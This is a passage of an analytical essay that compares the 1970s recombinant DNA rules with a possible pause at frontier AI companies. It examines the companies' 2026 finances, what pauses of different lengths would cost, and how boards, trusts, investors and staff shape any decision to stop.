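Companies had practical reasons to ask. Congress could still pass a law, and a company caught ignoring the guidelines would have given it a reason to do so. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already turned the NIH guidelines into local law in 1977, and other towns followed. Companies also needed a licence for the Cohen-Boyer patent, and Cohen had said in 1976 that Stanford meant to make commercial licensees follow the guidelines. Much of the early commercial work took place in university laboratories that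 depended on NIH grants. Selling insulin in the United States required approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and an applicant would not have wanted a reputation for evading safety rules.

NIH also made it easy to comply. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, describes its role towards industry as "quasi-regulatory". Fredrickson encouraged the members to accept the role until other agencies were ready to take over, and was later satisfied that they had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. So companies gave up some time and secrecy, but were not asked to abandon a product, and in return they got public reassurance from the government's experts.

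It is harder to know how well the companies complied. NIH did not inspect them. Its recombinant DNA office admitted it was "desperately understaffed" even for overseeing universities, and it had missed a breach at one of the country's best-known laboratories until a journalist called. Company scientists publish less than academics, so rivals had less chance to notice anything odd. There is no well-known case of a company breaking the guidelines in these years, but one could have gone undetected.

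### Money arrives and the rules loosen

Lilly signed its contract with Genentech in August 1978, as soon as the insulin experiment succeeded. It paid $500,000 upfront and promised royalties of 6 per cent of sales in return for the right to make and sell the insulin. Genentech went public on 14 October 1980, selling a million shares at $35 each. The price more than doubled within an hour and closed at about $71, although the company had no drug on the market. By then it had around 200 staff, and Time reported agreements with Lilly and two other drug companies, Hoffmann-La Roche and Kabi. The Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin in October 1982, less than nine years after Cohen and Boyer published their method.

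NIH relaxed its guidelines over the same period. It issued the first big revision in December 1978 and then revised them again about every three months. In 1980 and 1981 some scientists, including several organisers of the Asilomar conference, proposed abolishing the advisory committee and making the guidelines a voluntary code. Fredrickson and the committee's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept the committee but loosened the rules further. By about 1982 little was left of the original controls, and NIH had passed most of the remaining oversight to the universities' and companies' own committees.

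Evidence that the hazards were small was arriving over the same years, so these dates alone don't show that money loosened the rules. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in gut infections concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. Other biologists showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature. Researchers also discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms and that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that took in a natural human gene probably could not use it.

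NIH scientists also tested one of the fears behind the moratorium. Working under high containment, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria were far less effective at infecting mice than the virus itself.

The order of events helps somewhat to separate the two causes. Specialists' opinion had shifted by mid-1977, when Genentech had spent little more than its first $100,000. Some of the pressure to relax the rules also came from people with no product to sell. Maxine Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm in 1973, was complaining by early 1979 that the rules were loosening too slowly. So the evidence and academics' wish to get on with their research probably account for most of the 1978 revision. By 1980 the causes are much harder to separate, because many academics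 had ties to companies. Berg himself helped to found one, DNAX, that year.

### What the historians conclude

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, has made the strongest case for the influence of money. She argues in *Molecular Politics* that the science remained too uncertain throughout the period for the evidence alone to determine whether to keep the controls. She attributes the outcome to the power of elite biologists, who had defined the issue at Asilomar as a technical one that they were best placed to settle, and of the growing biotechnology industry, which then pressed for deregulation.

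*Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) traces the rise and fall of controls in the United States and Britain. The British advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and for about two years British policy differed from American policy, although scientists in both countries had the same evidence. After 1978, fear of losing out to foreign competitors overcame the unions' reservations, and the two countries' policies converged. The early difference is good evidence that politics affected the rules. The convergence is weaker evidence, since the policies would also have converged if the hazards had turned out to be small.

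Sally Smith Hughes, who wrote the history *Genentech: The Beginnings of Biotech*, focuses more on how the controversy shaped the business. In her work, the safety debate influenced both the handling of the Cohen-Boyer patent and Genentech's choice of synthetic DNA, and the patent was a turning point in the commercialisation of molecular biology. Yi draws on both historians, but his view of the rules is closer to Wright's. He argues that campaigns for deregulation and for private ownership of discoveries grew stronger together and contributed to the relaxation of the rules. He adds that by the late 1970s worries about safety had given way to arguments about patents, credit and competition.

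Walters, who served on the advisory committee, later saw the relaxation of the guidelines as a sign that the process had worked. He thought the worst fault of the 1976 guidelines was the lack of a clear procedure for revising them, and that Asilomar and the committee together delayed the research by two or three years at most.

Wright is right that the evidence left room for choice. But a regulator under no commercial pressure would probably also have relaxed these rules by 1982, though perhaps more slowly and with more attention to large-scale production, where experience was most limited and the most money was at stake. The insulin years give more reason to expect companies to follow rules than to accept pauses. Genentech and Lilly followed rules that left them a way to their product and became lighter as the evidence improved. No one asked them to give up the product, and the hazard never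 proved serious enough to require it.

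## What a pause would cost a frontier AI company

Like Genentech and Lilly, a frontier AI company that paused might still be able to sell its products, depending on what it stopped. It could stop training its next model, decide not to release a model it had already trained, or withdraw the models its customers were using. Only the last would cut off its income at once.

### The companies' finances in late 2026

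OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The company is private, so these figures come from reporters who saw what it told investors, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In the second quarter it had lost $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, so its loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted loss is not a measure of cash spent, and it leaves out stock-based pay, which came to another $2.6 billion according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

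Anthropic had to publish its accounts because it was about to sell shares to the public. It took in $17 billion in the same quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Excluding stock-based pay and a large charitable charge, it made a profit of 15 per cent of revenue. The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

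Both companies have to order compute, the chips and data centres that train and run their models, long before they know how much they will need. On 10 November Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, most of it for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. OpenAI, as a private company, does not have to publish such a schedule.

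The big cloud companies, a group that normally includes Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, were on course to invest about $800 billion in 2026, according to Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026). Much of Anthropic's $900.9 billion will go to companies in this group.

### Training, release and sales

Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on models it has not yet released. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on compute for developing future models and $2.4 billion on compute for serving customers, and had revenue of $16.3 billion, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). If a company with these accounts stopped developing new models, it would keep its revenue, at least until customers began to leave, and would need only about a fifth of the compute. A ban on large training runs alone would free less compute, since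 the $9.7 billion also covered smaller experiments and presumably safety research.

How much of this a company could save depends on its contracts, but Anthropic was short of compute in the third quarter. Compute and infrastructure cost it about $9.9 billion, or 58 per cent of revenue, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the same accounts. About $5 billion of that went on capacity bought at short notice. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, noted that such capacity costs more than the capacity Anthropic usually books 12 to 18 months ahead. If Anthropic had paused training that summer, it could have moved some of its own machines from research to customers and avoided part of the $5 billion, even with its long contracts in force.

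Holding back a finished model saves very little, because the company has already paid to train it. The older models keep selling, so the company loses only the extra revenue the new one would have brought in. Its researchers keep working and may have something better to release by the end of the pause. A release pause therefore probably costs less than a training pause of the same length, leaving aside the compute spending that a training pause would save. A release pause also protects against fewer dangers. Anthropic believes that its models will soon be able to speed up AI development "dramatically", Deutscher reported, and a company can still use an unreleased model for that work.

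Withdrawing existing models would be far more expensive. At third-quarter rates, it would cost Anthropic $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion every three months, while most of their expenses continued. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which might require such a withdrawal, depending on which models the law covered. A company might also have to withdraw a model if it discovered a serious danger after release.

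Google could afford a pause more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have little to sell besides AI models. Google took in about $128 billion in the third quarter, 财经网 reported, and most of its income comes from advertising and other businesses it built before it sold AI models.

### Sunk costs and bills still to come

A pause does not change what a company has already spent on training. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has spoken of "a really big upfront cost to train the models", as Buntz reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). A company earns that money back by selling the model it has trained, and a pause in training the next one does not prevent that. Executives may still feel they must keep training new models to recover the money.

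Compute commitments are harder to dismiss, because the company would still have to find the money during a pause. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that it pays only as they deliver the capacity. A pause would not add to these sums, but it might slow the growth Anthropic is counting on to pay them. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

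Some of the commitments are also conditional or can be terminated. In an earlier version of Anthropic's filing, these came to $213.8 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). For example, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel it on ninety days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic could therefore leave that contract for less than $4 billion.

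Anthropic could pay its bills for the next year without any growth. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $70.7 billion due in the following twelve months. Its share offering in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over a year, close to the amount due, though it also has salaries and other costs to pay.

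The years after that are harder. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic has to find about $381 billion, or roughly $117 billion a year, which is far more than it earns now. A three-month pause would have little effect on its ability to find that money, but an open-ended pause lasting two or three years might prevent it from doing so.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expected to beat about nine times out of ten. If Anthropic still plans this way, a short pause might leave its growth no lower than it has planned for.

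OpenAI has less room to pause because it is already losing money. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The first part of that funding round brought in $11 billion, about as much as the company loses in a quarter. These losses make OpenAI dependent on its investors' patience, but they also mean it could save a good deal by training less.

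### The cost of a three-month delay

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the revenue growth a company would lose in a short pause. Suppose its revenue is R this quarter and grows smoothly by a factor of g each year, so each quarter's revenue is g^(1/4) times the previous quarter's. A pause holds revenue at R for one quarter, and then growth resumes at the old rate.

Without the pause, the next four quarters bring in Rg^(1/4), Rg^(1/2), Rg^(3/4) and Rg. With the pause, they bring in R, Rg^(1/4), Rg^(1/2) and Rg^(3/4). Three of the amounts appear in both lists, so the loss over the year is Rg − R, or R(g − 1).

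OpenAI's third quarter gives R = $10 billion. The figures in the table are in billions of dollars and cover the year after a pause begins, if revenue would otherwise have tripled (g = 3) or grown by half (g = 1.5).

| Quarter | g = 3, no pause | g = 3, pause | g = 1.5, no pause | g = 1.5, pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 22.8 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
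| 4 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Year | 83.3 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 46.9 |

The pause costs $20 billion at g = 3, about a quarter of the year's revenue, and $5 billion at g = 1.5, about a tenth. In both cases the company still earns more than it would at its present rate.

OpenAI's revenue recently grew nearly threefold according to The Straits Times, or 2.6 times according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The lower figure would make the loss $16 billion. The loss depends heavily on g, and nobody knows what g will be next year. OpenAI grew by 18 per cent in the second quarter and by almost 50 per cent in the third. A year at the second-quarter rate would make g about 1.9 and the loss about $9 billion, while a year at the third-quarter rate would make g about 5 and the loss about $40 billion. The same method gives a loss of about $62 billion for Anthropic, which grew by 47 per cent in the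 third quarter, but that is almost certainly too high because Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

The calculation also assumes that all revenue growth comes from new models, which exaggerates the loss. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to price cuts and to a greater focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. A company could keep cutting prices and signing up customers during a pause.

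The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, because the company would spend less on compute to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on this compute for each dollar of revenue. If OpenAI's costs are similar, losing $20 billion in sales would reduce its profit by about $17 billion.

A pause would also save money on training. OpenAI's adjusted costs (its revenue plus its loss) were almost $21 billion in the third quarter. At g = 1.5, it would need to avoid about a quarter of those costs to make up for the $5 billion. At g = 3, it would need to avoid nearly all of them, which is impossible while it is still serving customers.

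However, the loss would continue after the first year. If revenue kept tripling, but three months behind schedule, the company would lose another $60 billion in the second year. Growth cannot continue at that rate indefinitely. If revenue eventually levels off, the total loss equals the difference between quarterly revenue at its peak and quarterly revenue today, because each quarter's shortfall is the gap between that quarter's revenue and the previous quarter's. A three-month pause would therefore cost OpenAI about $90 billion over many years if its revenue eventually reaches $100 billion a quarter, and close to nothing if its revenue is already near its peak.

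This makes it hard to argue both that AI companies will become enormously rich and that they cannot afford a short delay. Higher future revenue makes a delay cost more in dollars, but it also makes the company much richer. Berkowitz makes a similar point about the slowdown that the heads of the leading companies endorsed in September 2026. He writes that most people realise there is too much money at stake to simply stop, but that the choice may be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches".

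### What a company loses by stopping alone

The calculation so far leaves out competitors. A company that paused alone could lose customers to them, whereas if every leading company paused for the same three months, customers would have few better models to switch to. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn reports that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it now takes in in a quarter.

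If customers who account for a tenth of revenue left during the pause and never returned, the loss over the year in the example above would rise from $20 billion to about $26 billion at g = 3, and from $5 billion to almost $10 billion at g = 1.5. For a slow-growing company, losing those customers would cost about as much as the delay itself.

The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how quickly customers switch. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a rough patch, with users disliking several of its new models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and OpenAI's recovered. But Anthropic still added more than $5 billion of quarterly revenue, so customers did not desert it as soon as a rival had a better product. A company that released nothing might do considerably worse, since Anthropic kept releasing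 new models throughout.

Prices would also fall while the company waited. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or by nearly half every three months. If a company had to match that decline, after a three-month pause it would have to sell the same model for about half as much, and would need almost twice as much use to earn the same revenue.

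Actual revenue has been much less sensitive than this. Anthropic put the effect of its own price reductions and discounts between the second and third quarters at about $600 million, or roughly 5 per cent of second-quarter revenue. Epoch AI measured the cheapest way to reach a score, whereas many of Anthropic's customers pay extra for the best model available. Their willingness to pay extra protects a company while its model is among the best, but a company that pauses alone gives up that position. It could reduce the loss by making its existing models cheaper to run, which a pause on more capable models need not rule out.

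Anthropic's own account of its business supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if it is the only company to do so, but will not slow down alone. A company selling shares has reason to stress competition, because it can be sued for playing down a risk, but the finances support Anthropic's account. The cost of a short joint pause looks bearable, while a company that stopped alone would be relying on its customers not to leave.

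If its contracts allowed, a company that paused alone could rent out its idle chips, which would be valuable, judging by the premium that Anthropic paid for compute at short notice. In a joint pause the price would drop, because every company would have chips to spare. But the most likely renters in a lone pause would be rivals that were still training, so a company that paused for safety would be speeding up the work it wanted to slow.

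### The wider economy

People who say that too much money is at stake are often thinking of the whole economy. Goldman Sachs forecast in August 2026 that AI investment would reach 1.8 per cent of American GDP that year, 2.5 per cent in 2027 and 2.8 per cent in 2028, according to the Clark Center Forum. In September the economist Justin Wolfers compared AI investment with a year or two of GDP growth. The American economy usually grows by about 2 per cent a year. If all AI investment disappeared in 2026 and nothing replaced it, there would be a serious recession, but output would still be roughly at its 2025 level, or somewhat lower once people who had lost their jobs spent less.

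Even this assumes that nothing would take AI's place. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the American political writer Matthew Yglesias (2026) answers a reader who asked whether a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and sink the economy. He says many people subtract data-centre construction, which accounts for much of recent growth, and conclude that growth would have been far lower without it. He thinks this is a mistake because the rest of the economy would adjust, and the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. Electricians who wire data centres can wire houses and factories. His argument works better for a gradual slowdown than for a sudden stop, because people and money take time to move.

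A pause in training would not stop construction straight away. Anthropic books most of its capacity more than a year ahead, its commitments run to 2045, and it could use new data centres to serve customers. Investment would fall sharply only if companies and their lenders expected a long pause, or decided that AI would earn much less than they had hoped. The 1.8 per cent is therefore close to an upper limit on the direct loss of spending in the first year, and a three-month pause with a fixed end would probably cause a much smaller loss.

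The financial risk is harder to estimate. According to the Clark Center Forum, investors were worrying in September 2026 about overvalued shares, the market's dependence on a few companies, and circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another. Cape Fear Advisors describes one such arrangement, in which a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, which helped design the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. If a pause made lenders doubt that Anthropic would pay its rent, Broadcom's shareholders would suffer too. Yglesias's point about idle resources does not apply to these losses, because a lender cannot recover money lost on a bad loan the way an electrician can find another job.

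Other events besides a pause could start such losses. The Clark Center Forum's concern was the size of the boom, and the same shares could fall if AI disappointed investors. If the boom is fragile, a later pause would be riskier because more people would have lent against it. Anthropic's purchase commitments alone rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later. Anyone who thinks the companies will have to pause at some point therefore has a financial reason as well as a safety reason to want the pause soon.

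## How investors, boards and staff shape a decision to stop

Paul Berg suspended his tumour-virus experiment in 1971 without needing anyone's approval, although Stanford employed him and public grants paid for the work. At an AI company, the chief executive can usually order a pause, but the board can replace the chief executive, other people choose the board, and investors and staff can put pressure on all of them. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow down at any time.

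### What directors owe their shareholders

American law allows a board to pause even at the expense of profit, though people often assume otherwise. Directors of an ordinary corporation must inform themselves properly before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith and not for their own benefit (the duty of loyalty). If they do both, courts apply the "business judgment rule" and do not ask whether the decision was wise. A board that paused training because it feared a disaster, lawsuits or a government crackdown would have ordinary business reasons, and a shareholder who sued would probably lose. The board's legal position would be weaker if it announced that it was sacrificing its shareholders' interests for the good of humanity.

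A public benefit corporation, the legal form of both Anthropic and OpenAI, can give that reason openly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

A public benefit corporation's directors may pause development, but the legal form doesn't require them to. Directors who believed that a less careful rival would take the lead could cite the company's public benefit purpose as a reason to continue. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests, so the people a dangerous model might harm cannot.

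### Who can give the order

Anthropic has largely separated ownership from control. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trustees in October included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. People who bought shares in November's offering split the other 49.9 per cent, and partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares with no vote. Investors therefore cannot vote out a board that pauses development, however much of the company they own.

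The trustees cannot order a pause themselves. The prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They would have to appoint directors willing to overrule or replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Even the board's role is unclear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

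Directors chosen by the trust first outnumbered the others in April 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from that summer on who could stop Anthropic. By early October one of the trust's seats was empty, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If the board had split that way over a pause, Amodei would have decided the matter. Mowshowitz found that the founders and staff can also overrule the trust if they act together, because employees hold a special class of voting shares. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. So far, the trust is known to have used its power only to appoint directors.

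OpenAI's outside overseers have more direct power. Since October 2025 the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the company through its right to appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted both arrangements in an agreement with California's attorney general. Normally, though, an internal group assesses each model, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release.

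The committee has power over releases, but the agreement as Stokel-Walker describes it does not mention training. To stop a training run against Altman's wishes, the foundation would probably have to work through the company's board, where many of the foundation's own directors also sit. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The foundation also owns 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in November. A pause that cut the company's value by a tenth would therefore cost the foundation more than $30 billion on paper. OpenAI has tried to reduce the conflict. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends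 the company's board without a vote. There is no well-known case of the committee halting a release.

Google DeepMind has no such overseer of its own. It is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet, an ordinary corporation. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and chairs it, can recommend a pause, and he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. Alphabet's management would have to agree to a pause, and the company could afford one because most of its income comes from elsewhere.

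SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk runs both and controls most of SpaceX's votes, so he could order a pause with less risk of removal than the leaders of the other companies. But SpaceX has no body comparable to the trust or the foundation that could order one against his wishes. xAI was itself a benefit corporation until it gave up that status in 2024.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

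Only an earlier version of OpenAI's arrangement has faced a serious test. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI had investors, but its non-profit board controlled the company and had no obligation to them, so on paper the directors had complete power.

The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive failed in four days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Staff were also expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. According to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), the board offered Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Altman's job or a merger of the two companies, but he declined both. Altman returned, and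 most of the directors who had removed him left.

The directors were not trying to stop anything, so these events do not prove, as people often claim, that no board can stop an AI company. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety, had led to the dismissal. The directors also explained themselves so little that employees who might have accepted a safety reason never heard one. A board that kept a popular chief executive and announced a three-month pause with salaries paid would be asking much less of its staff.

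The episode does show that control of the board is not enough. Microsoft had no vote on the dismissal, but it could offer money, computing capacity and jobs, so the staff could credibly threaten to rebuild the company elsewhere. If one company paused alone, its rivals could make its researchers the same offer, but if all the leading companies paused together, those researchers would have few places to go.

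### Staff who own shares

A pause that lowered a company's share price would cost its employees money, and Anthropic's employees are now better placed to sell their shares. Some had sold privately before the offering, and *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* described the offering as a chance for many more to cash out. This could make employees either more or less willing to support a pause. Those whose wealth is all on paper have a strong reason to resist one, while those who have sold enough to retire on can afford to support one or to resign in protest.

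Anthropic's seven founders have much more at stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the price on 20 November. They have all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would leave each with over $4 billion. Nobody with that much money needs the share price to rise, so personal greed would be a poor explanation for a refusal to pause. They may still want the money for the causes they plan to support, or for the company itself.

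In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to get their way. Anthropic's structure in effect formalizes part of that power, because its employees can join the founders in a vote against the trust. If trust-appointed directors ordered a pause that the founders opposed, people whose wealth depended on the company's growth would hold the deciding votes.

Employees' wealth need not decide how they vote. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to back work on ways to slow AI development. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of acting irresponsibly. Unlike Berg's decision, his resignation stopped no experiment, because the company could carry on without him. But it had some influence, since Huamani and Chan place the chief executives'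 calls for a slowdown directly after it.

### Investors, suppliers and share offerings

Investors without votes can still refuse to provide more money. OpenAI's losses expose it to this. Anthropic is much less exposed for now, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from November's offering and a concurrent private sale (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

Some of Anthropic's shareholders are also its suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in November, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom, which already supplied Anthropic with computing equipment and had offered to lend it money to help pay for that equipment, bought about $1 billion. Such partners have mixed interests in a pause, because as suppliers they will want Anthropic to stay solvent and keep ordering, and as shareholders they will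 want it to grow. Google also competes with Anthropic and would gain customers if Anthropic paused alone.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* gives an example of a partner that had influence without a vote. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive told the White House about a reported way round the safeguards on Anthropic's newest model. At least five other companies also raised the matter with senior officials. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it suspended both models worldwide within hours. This was the most expensive way to stop, and Anthropic's directors had not chosen it.

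The essay also argues that customers and investors reward restraint they can see. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of revenue were at risk. Its valuation nevertheless rose from $380 billion that month to $965 billion in late May. According to the essay, restraint in training earns no such reward because outsiders cannot observe it. That is true of a company that quietly delays a training run, but much less so of one that announces a pause. The Anthropic case is also only partly comparable to a pause, because the company turned away one customer while its other business grew very quickly, and a pause would put that growth in question.

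Listing shares on a stock exchange adds pressure from people who watch the price every day. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors would value the stock less because Anthropic must weigh the public benefit. Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that the founders' special share would help insulate them from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone who bought shares after that would find it hard to argue that a pause for safety was unforeseeable. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price of $83.

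On 11 September 2026 Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). According to Berkowitz's summary, Altman reasoned that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Altman added that OpenAI had kept its complicated structure for moments like this, when it might need to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

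The delay is weak evidence of restraint. Ma notes that OpenAI was already leaning towards postponing the offering in June, when markets were volatile and SpaceX's shares had jumped after its offering and then tumbled. Altman may have given a safety reason for a decision that also made financial sense. Waiting did not slow any training run, and it left OpenAI dependent on private investors, who can press a company out of public view. Still, Altman turned down a chance to raise a great deal of money while the company was making heavy losses, so the need for cash was evidently not the deciding factor.

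### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also try to bind itself in advance. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, setting out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise had limits from the start. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", and it reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

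Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are now in the second group, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The revision weakened the earlier promise by making a pause depend on competitors.

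The company's main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a founder and its chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the government had been slow to act on safety, and that some of the strictest security measures might be impossible for one company to achieve.

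Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the revised policy as a broken promise, and that some concluded AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. GovAI was more sympathetic, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It accepted that the competitive problem was real and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, but warned that companies that had copied the original policy might weaken theirs too.

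The essay links the change to money, pointing out that Anthropic loosened the policy in stages as its valuation rose and raised $30 billion in the same month as the last step. The timing would also fit a response to rivals, who were improving their models over the same years. Anthropic did not mention investors among its reasons, but it probably would not have done so even if they had asked for the change. It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused and others did not, had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had put the company at any disadvantage.

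Amodei made a narrower commitment in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. No test or outside body would decide whether that condition had been met, so the commitment depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

### Ownership or the sums involved

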